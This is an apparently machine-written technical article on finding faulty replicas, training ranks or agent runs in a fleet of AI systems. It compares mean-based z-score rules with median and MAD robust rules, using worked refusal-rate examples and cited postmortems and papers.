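# Finding faulty instances in a fleet of AI systems: median-based and mean-based anomaly rules

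## Fleets, telemetry and the choice of a baseline

Fleet anomaly detection means finding faulty members of a group of similar systems by measuring all of them and looking for the ones that differ. Operators of AI systems need it because many faults raise no error message. A model server can keep answering, a machine can keep computing and an agent can finish its task while doing the work badly, and the fault can't be seen in any single record. It may be visible when the system is compared with how such systems normally behave. Normal behavior is hard to estimate, however, because some of the data used may come from the faulty systems.

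An *instance* is one monitored unit, and a *fleet* is the set of instances that an operator compares with one another. The choice of unit depends on what the operator runs.

A company that serves a language model to many users runs many copies of it, called replicas, on separate servers. A load balancer, the software that distributes incoming requests, passes each request to one of them. Replicas should be interchangeable, but sometimes they are not. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing bug that began on 5 August 2025 and sent some requests for the company's Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. The bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Other users still got normal answers, so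 the complaints contradicted each other. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Comparing servers is a natural way to look for a fault like this, which is present on some servers and absent on others.

In a training cluster, the instances are machines, single GPUs, or worker processes, which engineers call ranks. Thousands of them work on one model and exchange results at every step, so they all have to wait for the slowest. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026), an account of Amazon's monitoring system, deals with "grey nodes", machines that pass the standard health checks but run slowly under real work. Waiting also makes the source of a fault harder to identify. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) notes that when one rank gets stuck, a healthy rank waiting for it may be the first to report a timeout.

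Agents, which are language models that call tools and act over many steps, form a looser kind of fleet, where an instance can be a long-lived agent or one completed run. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) treats completed runs as the fleet and judges each run against the others. Its evidence comes from a synthetic testbed of 220 runs over 120 bundles of audit documents, with no production data.

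### From raw records to one number

Monitoring software records each thing an instance does. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for these records. Under its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the record of one agent call can include the agent's identifier and version, the model, the numbers of input and output tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes), the reason generation stopped and the type of any error. The field names may still change, since the conventions have the status "Development". The project has moved the conventions to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*.

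A *telemetry statistic* is a number that the operator computes for one instance over one time window. To get an agent's tool-error rate for Tuesday, for example, the operator collects Tuesday's records of that agent's tool calls, counts those with an error type and divides by the total. Twelve errors in 400 calls give a rate of 3%. Operators compute all the usual statistics this way, by selecting one instance's records from the window and reducing them to a number.

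| Statistic | Raw material | Value for one instance and window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal rate | Answers, each marked as a refusal or not | Refusals ÷ answers |
| Answer length | Output-token counts | Average tokens per answer |
| Tool-error rate | Records of tool calls | Calls with an error ÷ all calls |
| Token log-probability | Probability p that the model gave to each token it wrote | Average of log p |
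| Activation mean | Activation vectors h | Average of h, entry by entry, or of one chosen entry |
| Activation norm | Activation vectors h | Average of ‖h‖ |
| Distance from a reference | Activation vectors h and a reference vector r | ‖(average of h) − r‖ |
| Hardware counter | Periodic readings of temperature, clock speed, power draw or network errors | Average reading, or total for error counts |

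Some of these require little beyond standard telemetry, and others take more work. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* defines seven metrics, all of them token counts or timings. Operation durations are labelled with the kind of operation and the error type, so an operator can calculate a tool-error rate from them. Measuring a refusal rate requires running a classifier over the text of the answers, but OpenTelemetry makes message content opt-in and warns that it probably contains personal data. Anthropic met the same obstacle when its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. An operator can avoid much of this problem by counting refusals inside the serving system and exporting only the count.

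The records must also identify the instance. Under the conventions, they should include the address of the server behind any proxy, but only if that address is available to the client. A customer whose requests pass through a load balancer may be unable to tell which replica answered, and so unable to compare instances.

A faulty server's own token log-probabilities could look normal if the fault is in the probabilities themselves. On 25 August 2025, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context, so an English question might get an answer containing Thai characters. Scoring the same text with a healthy copy of the model should expose such an error.

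Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute as it produces an answer. For each token, each layer outputs a vector h, often with thousands of entries, and its norm ‖h‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. OpenTelemetry's seven metrics don't include activations, so an operator has to read them inside the serving or training code. Where they are read matters during training, because machines combine their results and, as Wang notes, one corrupted contribution then spreads to every healthy machine. Activation statistics collected after that may show that something is wrong without showing which machine caused it.

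Hardware counters are easier to collect. Liu and colleagues poll theirs every 30 to 60 seconds. One GPU at 50 °C ran at 1.93 GHz, while another at 77 °C had throttled to 1.38 GHz. The team also saw machines that did less useful computation even though their utilisation and clock speed looked normal. These machines drew 10–15% less power than the cluster average, so no single counter would have caught both problems.

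Shorter windows reveal a fault sooner, but they hold fewer events, so the measured rate is noisier. If a replica's true refusal rate is 2%, the expected number of refusals in 100 answers is two, but the measured rate can easily be 0% or 4%. In 10,000 answers, the expected number is 200, give or take about 14, and the measured rate will usually fall between 1.8% and 2.2%.

### The statistical vocabulary

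Suppose five replicas wrote answers that averaged 190, 190, 200, 210 and 210 tokens yesterday. The *mean* is the sum divided by the count, here 200 tokens. The *standard deviation* measures how far values typically lie from the mean. The differences from the mean are −10, −10, 0, 10 and 10, and their squares add up to 400. Dividing 400 by 4, one less than the number of values, gives 100, and the square root of 100 gives a standard deviation of 10 tokens. Some software divides by the full count instead, which makes the result slightly smaller.

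A *z-score* restates a value as a number of standard deviations from the mean:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

A replica at 210 tokens has a z-score of 1. Z-scores have no units, so an operator can apply the same cut-off to token counts, temperatures and error rates. Boston and colleagues flag an instance when its z-score passes 2, or 3 for timings, because healthy timing data already include some very long values. They flag deviations only in the direction that is a concern, such as an unusually low quality score.

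The *median* is the middle value when the values are sorted, which is again 200 here. With an even number of values, it is the average of the middle two. A *quantile* extends this to other fractions of the data. The 0.9 quantile is the value with nine tenths of the data at or below it, and the median is the 0.5 quantile.

An operator chooses between mean and median twice, and the two choices are easy to confuse. The first is how to reduce the thousands of answers from one replica to one number, and the second is how to combine the numbers from all the replicas into a summary of the fleet. Within a replica, standard telemetry is better suited to the mean, because a total and a count give the exact mean, while histogram buckets give only a rough median. The bucket boundaries that OpenTelemetry recommends for token counts rise by a factor of four, from 256 to 1,024 to 4,096, so a replica's typical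 answer can shrink from 900 tokens to 300 and stay in the same bucket. This limit doesn't apply across replicas, where the operator has every replica's number and can use whichever summary works better.

A *false alarm* is a healthy instance that a detection rule flags, and a *miss* is a faulty instance that it doesn't flag. *Recall* is the share of faulty instances that the rule flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged instances that are faulty. Liu and colleagues report 124 false alarms among 1,000 healthy samples and 78 misses among 1,000 faulty ones. Recall is therefore 922 out of 1,000, or 92.2%. Precision on those 2,000 samples is 922 out of 1,046 flags, or about 88%.

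The 88% precision depends on half of the samples being faulty, which no operator would expect of a working cluster. In a cluster of 1,000 machines with ten faulty ones, a rule with the same two error rates would flag about nine of the ten, along with about 123 healthy machines, and precision would fall to 7%. Recall would stay the same because it does not depend on the share of faulty machines. Each false alarm also takes a healthy machine out of service, so Liu and colleagues keep their early repair steps light and reversible.

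### Peers, the past or a trusted set

To compute a z-score, an operator needs estimates of the normal centre and spread. Together, these estimates are the *baseline*.

A baseline can come from the instance's own history. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes monitors that track a training job's loss (its prediction error) and gradient norm (the size of the correction at each step) and treat a large change, such as a fivefold increase, as a sign of a fault. This works when the workload is steady. Wang argues that the workload in large training runs is often unsteady because expected speed and numerical output vary with the layer, the input and the state of the model. A detector based on history would then need separate limits for each phase. History also doesn't help detect a fault that a replica has had since it started.

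A *trusted baseline* comes only from instances or runs that the operator already knows to be good, such as replicas that have just passed a thorough test. It is unaffected by how many of today's instances are faulty. But someone has to repeat the checks whenever the model, the hardware or the traffic changes, and the checks may be too weak to catch every fault. Liu and colleagues describe machines that pass the usual stress tests and brief communication tests but then lag behind their peers in production. A baseline built from such machines would include the fault.

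A *peer baseline* comes from the other instances in the same window. Nobody has to label instances as healthy or faulty beforehand, and the baseline moves with the workload. Suppose a news story prompts a wave of dangerous questions and every replica's refusal rate doubles overnight. Every replica would look faulty compared with its own past, but none would compared with its peers. Liu and colleagues say they compare machines within the same training job, rather than against fixed limits, because this adapts to the workload.

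Now suppose that a bad software update, rather than a news story, doubles every refusal rate. The numbers are the same as before, so the peer baseline again flags nothing, which is now a mistake. The historical baseline again flags every instance, but the operator can't tell from this whether an update or a news story caused the increase. Wang relies mainly on peer comparison and uses history as a supplement to detect slowdowns that all machines share.

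Whichever baseline the operator picks, it describes only usual behaviour, which may not be correct. *Monitoring AI systems* (Onnes, 2022) distinguishes anomaly detection, which models normal behaviour from data, from the decision about what the system ought to do, which people make from outside it. A replica that refuses twice as often as its peers may be the only one that applies the safety policy correctly, so a flag is only a reason to investigate.

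Peer comparison also rests on two assumptions. The instances must do comparable work, and most of them must be healthy.

Wang counts two ranks as peers only if they hold the same part of the model, and comparing their timing or numerical results also requires the same inputs. These conditions make the groups much smaller. One published training run on 3,072 GPUs had only six equivalent ranks in each group. Replicas behind a load balancer do roughly comparable work if the balancer spreads requests evenly. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to return to the same server. With such routing, a few heavy users can skew one replica's metrics for a whole day. Agent runs are the least comparable. Boston and colleagues describe an audit agent that handles a simple bank reconciliation in one session and a complicated analysis of many documents in the next, and a difference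 between those two runs may reflect only the task.

The assumption that most of the fleet is healthy is plausible for hardware that breaks one machine at a time, but less so for software that an operator installs everywhere at once. It can also conflict with the assumption that the machines do comparable work. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip, and comparing TPU servers only with other TPU servers makes the work more comparable. But the misconfiguration of 25 August went to the TPU servers, so this narrower group may have had no healthy majority left. Even a faulty minority can distort the peer baseline enough to escape detection, which statisticians call masking.

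### A running example

Twelve replicas of one model serve the same traffic behind a load balancer. The operator computes each replica's refusal rate for one day. The rates are invented and sorted by size for ease of reading.

| Replica | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal rate (%) | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

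Replicas 11 and 12 are faulty and the other ten are healthy, but the operator does not know this and has only the twelve numbers, with no labels, history or trusted replica. The question is which rule flags only replicas 11 and 12.

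## How faulty instances hide in a mean-and-variance baseline

The simplest rule to try on the twelve replicas is the *mean-and-variance rule*, which flags an instance if it lies more than a set number of standard deviations from the fleet mean. The usual number is three. The twelve refusal rates have a mean of 2.67% and a standard deviation of 1.57 percentage points, so replicas 11 and 12, at 6.0%, each get a z-score of

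(6.0 − 2.667) / 1.566 = 2.13

and the rule flags neither. The ten healthy replicas on their own have a mean of 2.0% and a standard deviation of only 0.18 points. Against that baseline, a rate of 6.0% is about 22 standard deviations out. The two faulty replicas raised the mean by two thirds of a point, but they also made the standard deviation more than eight times as large, and that is why they escaped.

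*Contamination* is the presence of faulty instances in the data from which the operator computes the baseline. Its share, written ε, is 2/12 here, or about 17%. A faulty instance counts as contamination even if its value looks ordinary. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, illustrate this with twenty invented measurements, of which one is 17.64 and the rest lie between 7.3 and 8. They suppose that a wrongly set instrument produced four of the twenty. Three of those four look ordinary, so comparing the values would not reveal them. Faulty instances damage the baseline mainly when their values are extreme.

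*Masking* occurs when faulty instances escape detection because they have distorted the baseline, as replicas 11 and 12 did. A rule can also miss a small fault without masking. If such a fault had raised one replica's refusal rate to 2.3%, the rule would have missed it even with a perfect baseline.

*Swamping* is the opposite error, in which a rule flags healthy instances because faulty ones have distorted the baseline. Suppose the operator knows from experience that healthy replicas stay close together, and so flags any replica more than 0.5 points from the fleet mean. The ten healthy replicas alone have a mean of 2.0%, and the rule flags none of them. Adding the two faulty replicas raises the mean to 2.67%, so the rule flags the eight healthy replicas at 2.1% or below along with the two faulty ones. The three-deviation rule doesn't swamp this fleet, because the faulty replicas also increase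 the standard deviation, which keeps the healthy replicas' scores between −0.62 and −0.23. The same faulty replicas can therefore cause masking under one rule and swamping under another.

### Why a bigger fault doesn't help

In a small fleet, making a fault worse can't push the z-score past 3. Suppose nine of ten replicas refuse exactly 2% of requests. If the tenth refuses 6%, the mean is 2.4%, the standard deviation is 1.26 points and the tenth replica's z-score is 2.85. If it refuses every request, the mean rises to 11.8% and the standard deviation to 31 points, so its z-score is still 2.85.

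The reason is that the instance contributes to the standard deviation by which the rule divides its distance. Let the judged instance lie a distance d above the mean of a fleet of n. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so the other n − 1 deviations add up to −d. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at −d/(n − 1) each, and it then comes to d²/(n − 1). The sum of all n squares is therefore at least

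d² + d²/(n − 1) = d² · n/(n − 1)

Dividing by n − 1 gives the smallest possible variance, and its square root gives the smallest possible standard deviation, d√n/(n − 1). The z-score is d divided by the standard deviation, so

z ≤ (n − 1)/√n

The maximum score depends only on the size of the fleet, not on the distance d. Iglewicz and Hoaglin credit this result to a 1988 paper by Shiffler. The maximum is 1.79 for five instances, 2.85 for ten and 3.02 for eleven. A three-deviation rule can therefore never fire in a fleet of ten, and in a fleet of eleven it can fire only if the healthy instances are almost identical. Software that divides by n instead of n − 1 has a slightly higher maximum, √(n − 1). For ten instances that is exactly 3, which a score can reach but not exceed.

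### Several faults at once

The rule can also fail in larger fleets, even though the ceiling for a single fault rises quickly with fleet size. With twelve replicas the ceiling is 3.18, but the rule still missed both faulty replicas because they masked each other.

Suppose that k faulty instances all lie a distance D above the n − k healthy ones, which are identical. The fleet mean is kD/n above the healthy value, so each faulty instance is (n − k)D/n from the mean. The squared deviations add up to D²k(n − k)/n. Dividing the distance by the resulting standard deviation gives

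z = √((n − k)/k) · √((n − 1)/n)

When k = 1, this equals the earlier ceiling. With n = 12 and k = 2, the ceiling is 2.14. Replicas 11 and 12 already score 2.13, so even if they refused every request, their scores would rise by only another 0.01.

| Fleet size | Ceiling, one faulty | Ceiling, two equally faulty | Most equally faulty instances that a cut-off of 3 can flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
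| 10 | 2.85 | 1.90 | 0 |
| 12 | 3.18 | 2.14 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.25 | 2.92 | 1 |
| 50 | 6.93 | 4.85 | 4 |
| 100 | 9.90 | 6.96 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 31.59 | 22.33 | 99 |

If the faults differ in size, the formula gives an upper limit on the score of the mildest of the k faulty instances. The worst instance may pass the cut-off, but it inflates the standard deviation, which makes the milder ones harder to find.

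In a large fleet, the second square root is close to 1, so the ceiling is about √((1 − ε)/ε), which equals 3 when ε is 10%. If ε is 10% or more, a three-deviation rule can't flag a group of equally faulty instances, however bad they are and however large the fleet is.

Detection gets harder well before contamination reaches 10%, the level at which a typical faulty instance cannot pass the cut-off, however large its fault. If faulty instances scatter as much as healthy ones and there is almost no contamination, a typical faulty instance passes when its fault is larger than 3 healthy standard deviations. The fault must be larger than about 4.4 standard deviations at 5% contamination, and larger than about 9.9 at 9%.

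In 1935 William R. Thompson proposed rejecting an observation if its distance from the sample mean, in standard deviations, exceeded a limit that depended on the sample size. Pearson and Chandra Sekar (1936), in *The Efficiency of Statistical Tools and A Criterion for the Rejection of Outlying Observations*, agreed that the criterion controlled the risk of rejecting good data, but asked whether it would find the bad data. They drew five small samples, four of ten values and one of fifteen, in which they thought anyone would see outliers at a glance. Thompson's criterion found an outlier only in the sample with a single stray value.

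Pearson and Chandra Sekar explained this by the ceiling on scores. They divided by n when computing the standard deviation, which makes the highest possible score √(n − 1) for one outlier and √((n − 2)/2) for two equal ones. They set Thompson's limit so that it would wrongly reject an average of one value in every ten clean samples. With that limit, a sample of fewer than 11 values can yield at most one rejection, and a sample of fewer than 22 at most two. Outliers on opposite sides also lower each other's scores. If one replica in a fleet of twelve refused far too often and another far too rarely, they could not both score above 2.35, dividing by n − 1. Pearson and Chandra Sekar concluded that the criterion works well for one outlier but may be "quite ineffective" for several, particularly in samples of up to 30 or 40.

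An operator seldom knows in advance that only one replica will be faulty. Suppose each of twenty replicas has a 5% chance of being faulty on a given day, independently of the others. On average, one replica is faulty per day, and a three-deviation rule could catch a single faulty replica. But two or more will be faulty on about 26% of days, which is 41% of the days with any fault. If their faults push the statistic in the same direction, the rule must miss at least one of them. Faults with a common cause would cluster more than this.

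Lowering the cut-off moves the blind point but doesn't remove it. For a cut-off of c standard deviations, the blind point is a contamination of 1/(1 + c²), which is 20% for a cut-off of 2. *Outlier detection* describes how Envoy, a load-balancing program, can compare the success rates of the servers in a cluster and temporarily take outliers out of service. *Outlier detection (proto)* gives Envoy's default limit as the mean minus 1.9 standard deviations, which puts the blind point at about 22%. Suppose that two servers in a cluster of nine fail every request and the other seven fail none. The two failing servers are only about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so this rule leaves both in service. Envoy also offers limits that don't compare servers with their peers, such as a number of consecutive errors or a fixed failure percentage, and either of those could catch them.

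Lowering the cut-off to 2 would also have worked in the running example, since 2.13 is more than 2. But with a third replica at about 6%, the ceiling would fall to 1.66, and the lower cut-off would miss all three. It also flags more healthy instances on days when nothing is wrong.

### Leaving the judged instance out

A faulty instance can go undetected because it inflates its own baseline. An obvious fix is to compute the mean and standard deviation from the other n − 1 instances, which statisticians call *leave-one-out* estimation.

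The leave-one-out rule works very well for a single fault. Without replica 12, the fleet in the running example has ten healthy replicas and one faulty one, replica 11. The plain rule gives replica 11 a score of 2.98 and misses it. The leave-one-out rule compares it with the ten healthy replicas and scores it at about 22.

Now put replica 12 back. The baseline for replica 11 again includes a faulty replica. Its mean is 2.36%, its standard deviation is 1.22 points, and replica 11 scores

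(6.0 − 2.364) / 1.218 = 2.98

Replica 12 gets the same score for the same reason, and the rule misses both.

The score of 2.98 appears twice because both calculations compare a replica at 6.0% with a baseline of ten healthy rates and one rate of 6.0%. In general, when a fleet has k equal faults, leaving the faulty instance being judged out of the baseline gives it the score that the plain rule would give in a fleet with one fewer instance and one fewer fault. The ceiling in the running example is therefore 3.02, the same as for a single fault among eleven replicas. Both faulty replicas would have to refuse about 7.7% of requests before the rule flagged them. With three equal faults among the twelve replicas, the ceiling would be 2.02. In a fleet of thousands, subtracting one from each count makes almost no difference, and the three-deviation rule still fails to flag equal faults once they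 make up about 10% of the fleet.

Switching to leave-one-out scores in effect only lowers the cut-off, by a lot in a small fleet and by almost nothing in a large one. For a fleet of a given size, an instance's leave-one-out score depends only on its plain z-score and rises with it, so the ranking of instances never changes. In a fleet of twelve, a leave-one-out cut-off of 3 flags exactly the same instances as a plain cut-off of 2.135. The faulty replicas have plain z-scores of 2.129, just too low to be flagged.

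### Removing what the rule flags, and repeating

Another common fix is to run the rule, remove the instances it flags, recompute the mean and variance from the rest, and repeat until it flags nothing. Removing the worst faults first is meant to expose the milder ones.

In the running example, the first pass flags nothing, so the procedure ends without removing anything. Pearson and Chandra Sekar also considered this repair and warned that even with obvious outliers the process "may never get started at all".

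Repeating the test after each removal can also stop too soon. Suppose replica 11 refuses 60% of requests instead of 6%, while replica 12 stays at 6%. The first pass gives replica 11 a score of 3.17 and removes it. The second pass has eleven replicas, one of them faulty, and gives replica 12 a score of 2.98. That is too low for removal, so the procedure stops with replica 12 classified as healthy.

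Each removal depends on a test that masking has already weakened. Testing only after all the removals avoids this problem. NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, a page from the US standards institute's manual for a statistics program, describes one way to do this, the generalized ESD test. The user chooses an upper bound r on the number of outliers. The program finds the value farthest from the mean, records its distance in standard deviations and removes it, however small the distance. It does this r times, recomputing the mean and standard deviation each time. It then compares the r recorded scores with r critical values. The number of outliers is the largest i for which the i-th score exceeds its critical value, even if earlier scores did not exceed theirs.

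The page works through 54 values with r set to 10. At the 5% significance level, the first three steps go as follows.

| Step | Value removed | Score | Critical value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.01 | 3.119 | 3.159 |
| 2 | 5.42 | 2.943 | 3.151 |
| 3 | 5.34 | 3.179 | 3.144 |

None of the later scores exceeds its critical value. A procedure that stops at the first failure finds no outliers here, while the generalized test finds three. The margin is thin, though, and at the 1% level the generalized test finds none either.

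For the twelve replicas, the same steps give scores of 2.13, 2.98 and 1.64, against 5% critical values of about 2.41, 2.36 and 2.29. The second score is the last to exceed its critical value, so the test flags two replicas, 11 and 12. According to NIST, the critical values are reasonably accurate for about 15 or more observations. Twelve is slightly fewer, but 2.98 is far enough above 2.36 that a small error in the critical value wouldn't change the result. So an operator can identify the faulty replicas with means and standard deviations, provided that each step removes the most extreme replica even when its score is below the critical value.

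The procedure requires the bound r to be at least as large as the number of faulty instances. The operator doesn't know that number, but NIST suggests choosing r a little high. The healthy values must also be roughly normal, or the test may flag the tail of a skewed distribution. NIST's page defines masking and swamping slightly differently, in terms of how many outliers the user tests for. Masking can occur when the user tests for too few and misses real outliers, because the untested ones still inflate the standard deviation, as described here. Swamping can occur when the user tests for too many and flags healthy values.

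Davies and Gather (1993), in *The identification of multiple outliers*, formalized the comparison of such methods. They define an outlier by its position relative to the model for the good observations, so the bad observations do not affect what counts as outlying. They then ask how much contamination an identification rule can withstand before it breaks down. Rules built on robust statistics, such as the median, reach the highest possible value. So does outward testing, which starts from a reduced sample and works back towards the full one, as the generalized ESD test does when it takes the largest i that passes. However, Davies and Gather found that the robust rules do better in the worst case.

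### Leave-one-out in a study of 220 agent runs

Boston and colleagues use both versions of the z-score in their study of an audit agent. To compare runs, they leave out the run they are judging, because a single anomalous run could otherwise inflate the reference distribution and mask its own deviation. To compare documents within a run, they use the mean and standard deviation of the whole run, including the document they are judging.

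Leaving the scored item out of its own baseline would have been more useful for comparing documents within a run than for comparing runs across the fleet. In a fleet of 220 runs, a single anomalous run could score up to 14.8 under the plain rule, so including it in the baseline did little to hide it. Leaving it out has the same effect as lowering the cut-off from 2.00 to 1.98. A run typically has only about ten documents, which limits a single document's score to about 2.85, so leaving that document out would have made a real difference.

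Two monitors that measure efficiency within a run are listed with the study's higher cut-off of 3.0, one of them also with 2.0. Every bundle in the testbed contains ten documents. With one value per document, no value can exceed a cut-off of 3.0, whichever divisor the software uses for the standard deviation. The published counts attribute none of the 10,453 findings to either monitor, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Another within-run monitor, which flags only low values and has a cut-off of 2.0, produced 18 findings in nine runs. At most one of ten values can be that far below their mean, so that monitor must have compared more than ten values or scored several things per document. The efficiency monitors may have done the same and found nothing unusual.

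The main experiment tested whether monitoring could reveal errors planted in the documents. Of the 120 bundles, 20 were clean and 100 contained one error each, such as a wrong total or an impossible sequence of dates. There were five types of error at four levels of difficulty, with five bundles for each combination. The agent also processed a clean version of each of the 100 bundles, for a total of 220 runs. The variation in the monitors' findings did not distinguish the runs with errors from the clean ones, contrary to what Boston and colleagues had expected.

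They attribute this to two defects in the agent, which they knew about beforehand. The agent read every document as if it were an invoice, and the step meant to compare related documents received none. The monitors therefore recorded the same problems whether or not a document contained an error. One monitor produced about 46 findings in every run, with a standard deviation of one. The authors say that these defects "mask" the errors, but the errors hardly affected the numbers that the monitors used. A better baseline would therefore not have revealed them, unlike errors masked by a distorted baseline.

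That explanation fits the defects well, but the design also made the comparison between runs harder. Of the 220 runs, 100 (45%) had errors. At a leave-one-out cut-off of 2.0, no more than 44 of 220 runs can exceed the cut-off in the same direction, whatever their values. Even if the agent had worked properly and every error had lowered its run's score, this rule would still have missed at least 56 of the 100. Planting errors in ten of the 220 runs would have kept the contamination below 5% and given the rule a fair test.

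## What the median and the median absolute deviation tolerate

Leave-one-out scores and repeated removal still use the mean and standard deviation but leave some instances out of the calculation. An operator can instead use estimates that a few faulty instances can't shift much. The median replaces the mean, and the *median absolute deviation* (MAD) usually replaces the standard deviation. The MAD is the median of the instances' distances from the fleet median.

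In the running example the two middle refusal rates are 2.0% and 2.1%, so the median is 2.05%. The twelve distances from it, sorted and in percentage points, are

0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25, 0.35, 3.95, 3.95

The sixth and seventh are both 0.15, so the MAD is 0.15 points. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 0.22 points, which is on the same scale as a standard deviation. The *robust z-score* is

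robust z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Replicas 11 and 12 each score 3.95/0.2224, or about 17.8. The most extreme healthy replica is number 1, at −1.6. Any cut-off from 2 to 17 therefore flags only the two faulty replicas. Their ordinary z-scores could not exceed 2.14, but their robust scores have no such ceiling. If both refused every request, each would have a robust score of about 440.

### Where 1.4826 and 3.5 come from

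Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.6745 standard deviations of its centre. The MAD of a large, clean fleet with normally distributed measurements is therefore about 0.6745 standard deviations, and multiplying it by 1/0.6745 = 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. *LaRA* (2026), which applies the MAD to measurements of a language model's internal representations, explains that this scaling lets existing thresholds keep their meaning when the scaled MAD replaces the standard deviation. The constant is right only for normal data. Hochenbaum, Vallis and Kejariwal (2017), in *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning*, give the general form, 1/Q(0.75), where Q(0.75) is the 0.75 quantile of the assumed distribution.

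*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) includes the constant 1.4826 in the MAD itself. Iglewicz and Hoaglin leave the MAD unscaled, multiply the distance from the median by 0.6745 instead, and call the resulting score a modified z-score. Both methods give the faulty replicas a score of 17.8. But an operator who multiplies the MAD by 1.4826 when the software has already done so gets scores that are a third too low.

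The usual cut-off of 3.5 also comes from Iglewicz and Hoaglin. They simulated 10,000 clean normal samples at each of three sizes and recorded the cut-offs that produced a given percentage of false labels.

| Sample size | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.41 | 4.19 | 5.08 |
| 20 | 3.26 | 3.78 | 4.25 |
| 40 | 3.22 | 3.60 | 3.92 |

Their text describes the percentages as shares of observations, but they must be shares of samples in which the rule labels at least one value, because 10% of normal observations lie beyond 1.64 standard deviations, far below 3.2. On this reading, a cut-off of 3.5 produces at least one false flag in 5% to 10% of clean samples of these sizes. Iglewicz and Hoaglin chose 3.5 to identify values worth investigating, not to justify discarding them. Rousseeuw and Hubert use 2.5 in their own example.

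One of Iglewicz and Hoaglin's worked examples shows both the benefit of the robust score and the limits of the cut-off. Eight of ten values lie between 0.89 and 1.11, and the other two are 0.76 and 2.34. The value 2.34 inflates the standard deviation so much that 0.76 gets an ordinary z-score of only −0.79. The robust scores are −4.72 for 0.76 and 25.73 for 2.34, and Iglewicz and Hoaglin are convinced that both values are outliers. That is hard to dispute for 2.34, but the evidence for 0.76 is weaker, because their table shows that a score as extreme as 4.72 occurs in 2.5% to 5% of clean samples of ten.

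### The breakdown point

Rousseeuw and Hubert define the *breakdown point* of an estimate as the smallest share of its n observations that someone must replace, with values of their choice, to make the estimate arbitrarily wrong.

Changing one observation can move the mean any distance, because adding Δ to one value adds Δ/n to the mean. The changed value also moves away from the new mean by (1 − 1/n)Δ. As shown earlier, the standard deviation is at least d√n/(n − 1) when one instance lies a distance d from the mean, so it also grows without limit. The mean and the standard deviation therefore both have a breakdown point of 1/n, which approaches zero as the fleet grows.

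Rousseeuw and Hubert illustrate this with five length measurements, one recorded as 63.1 instead of 6.31. The error raises the mean from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41, but leaves the median at 6.28 and the scaled MAD at 0.044. The wrong value's z-score is 1.79, the maximum possible for five observations, while its robust score is 1,277.5.

The median tolerates faulty instances because it depends on the order of the values. If the number of instances n is odd and fewer than half are faulty, all with very high values, the faulty values take the top places in the sorted list and a healthy value takes the middle place. The median is then that healthy value, however extreme the faulty ones are. If some faulty values are high and others low, their effects partly cancel, and the median still lies between the lowest and highest healthy values. Faulty values can reach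 the middle place and make the median arbitrarily extreme only when at least (n + 1)/2 instances are faulty. When n is even, n/2 are enough, because the median averages the two middle values and one of those can then be faulty. The breakdown point is therefore one half, or slightly more when n is odd.

As long as fewer than half of the instances are faulty, the MAD can't exceed R, the distance between the lowest and highest healthy values. The median then lies inside the healthy range, so every healthy instance is within R of it. More than half of the distances from the median are therefore at most R, and so is the median of those distances, which is the MAD.

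This argument also gives a guarantee for a particular fleet. Suppose that at least seven of the twelve replicas are healthy, with rates between 1.7% and 2.3%. Then R is at most 0.6, the median is at most 2.3%, and the upper limit of a 3.5 cut-off is at most

2.3 + 3.5 × 1.4826 × 0.6 = 5.4%

The rule flags every replica that refuses more than 5.4% of requests, whatever the other faulty replicas do. The actual limit for flagging is usually much lower. The next table starts with the two faulty replicas, then adds replicas 10, 9, 8 and 7 with the same fault, one at a time.

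| Replicas at 6.0% | Median (%) | MAD (points) | Robust z-score of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.05 | 0.15 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 0.15 | 17.8 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.20 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 0.30 | 8.9 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.7 |

The rule still flags every faulty replica when there are five of them. When there are six, the median falls halfway between a healthy replica's 2.0% and a faulty replica's 6.0%, and the rule flags nothing.

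Texts give slightly different exact figures for the breakdown point. Iglewicz and Hoaglin define it as the largest share of bad values that does not ruin the estimate, so the mean gets zero and the median of twelve values gets 5/12. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) counts bad observations added to the N good ones, which gives 1/(N + 1) for the mean. In a large fleet, all the definitions give about 0% for the mean and 50% for the median.

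An equivariant estimate of the centre can have a breakdown point of at most one half. Such an estimate moves with the data, so if every rate rises by one point, the estimate does too. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* restricts the comparison to equivariant estimates because a constant has a breakdown point of 1, since no data can move it, but can't follow a change in the workload. An operator who always takes 2% as the normal refusal rate is using a constant. With an equivariant estimate, if six replicas refuse 2% of requests and six refuse 6%, the operator can't tell from the rates alone which six are faulty. A later section covers fleets in which most instances are faulty.

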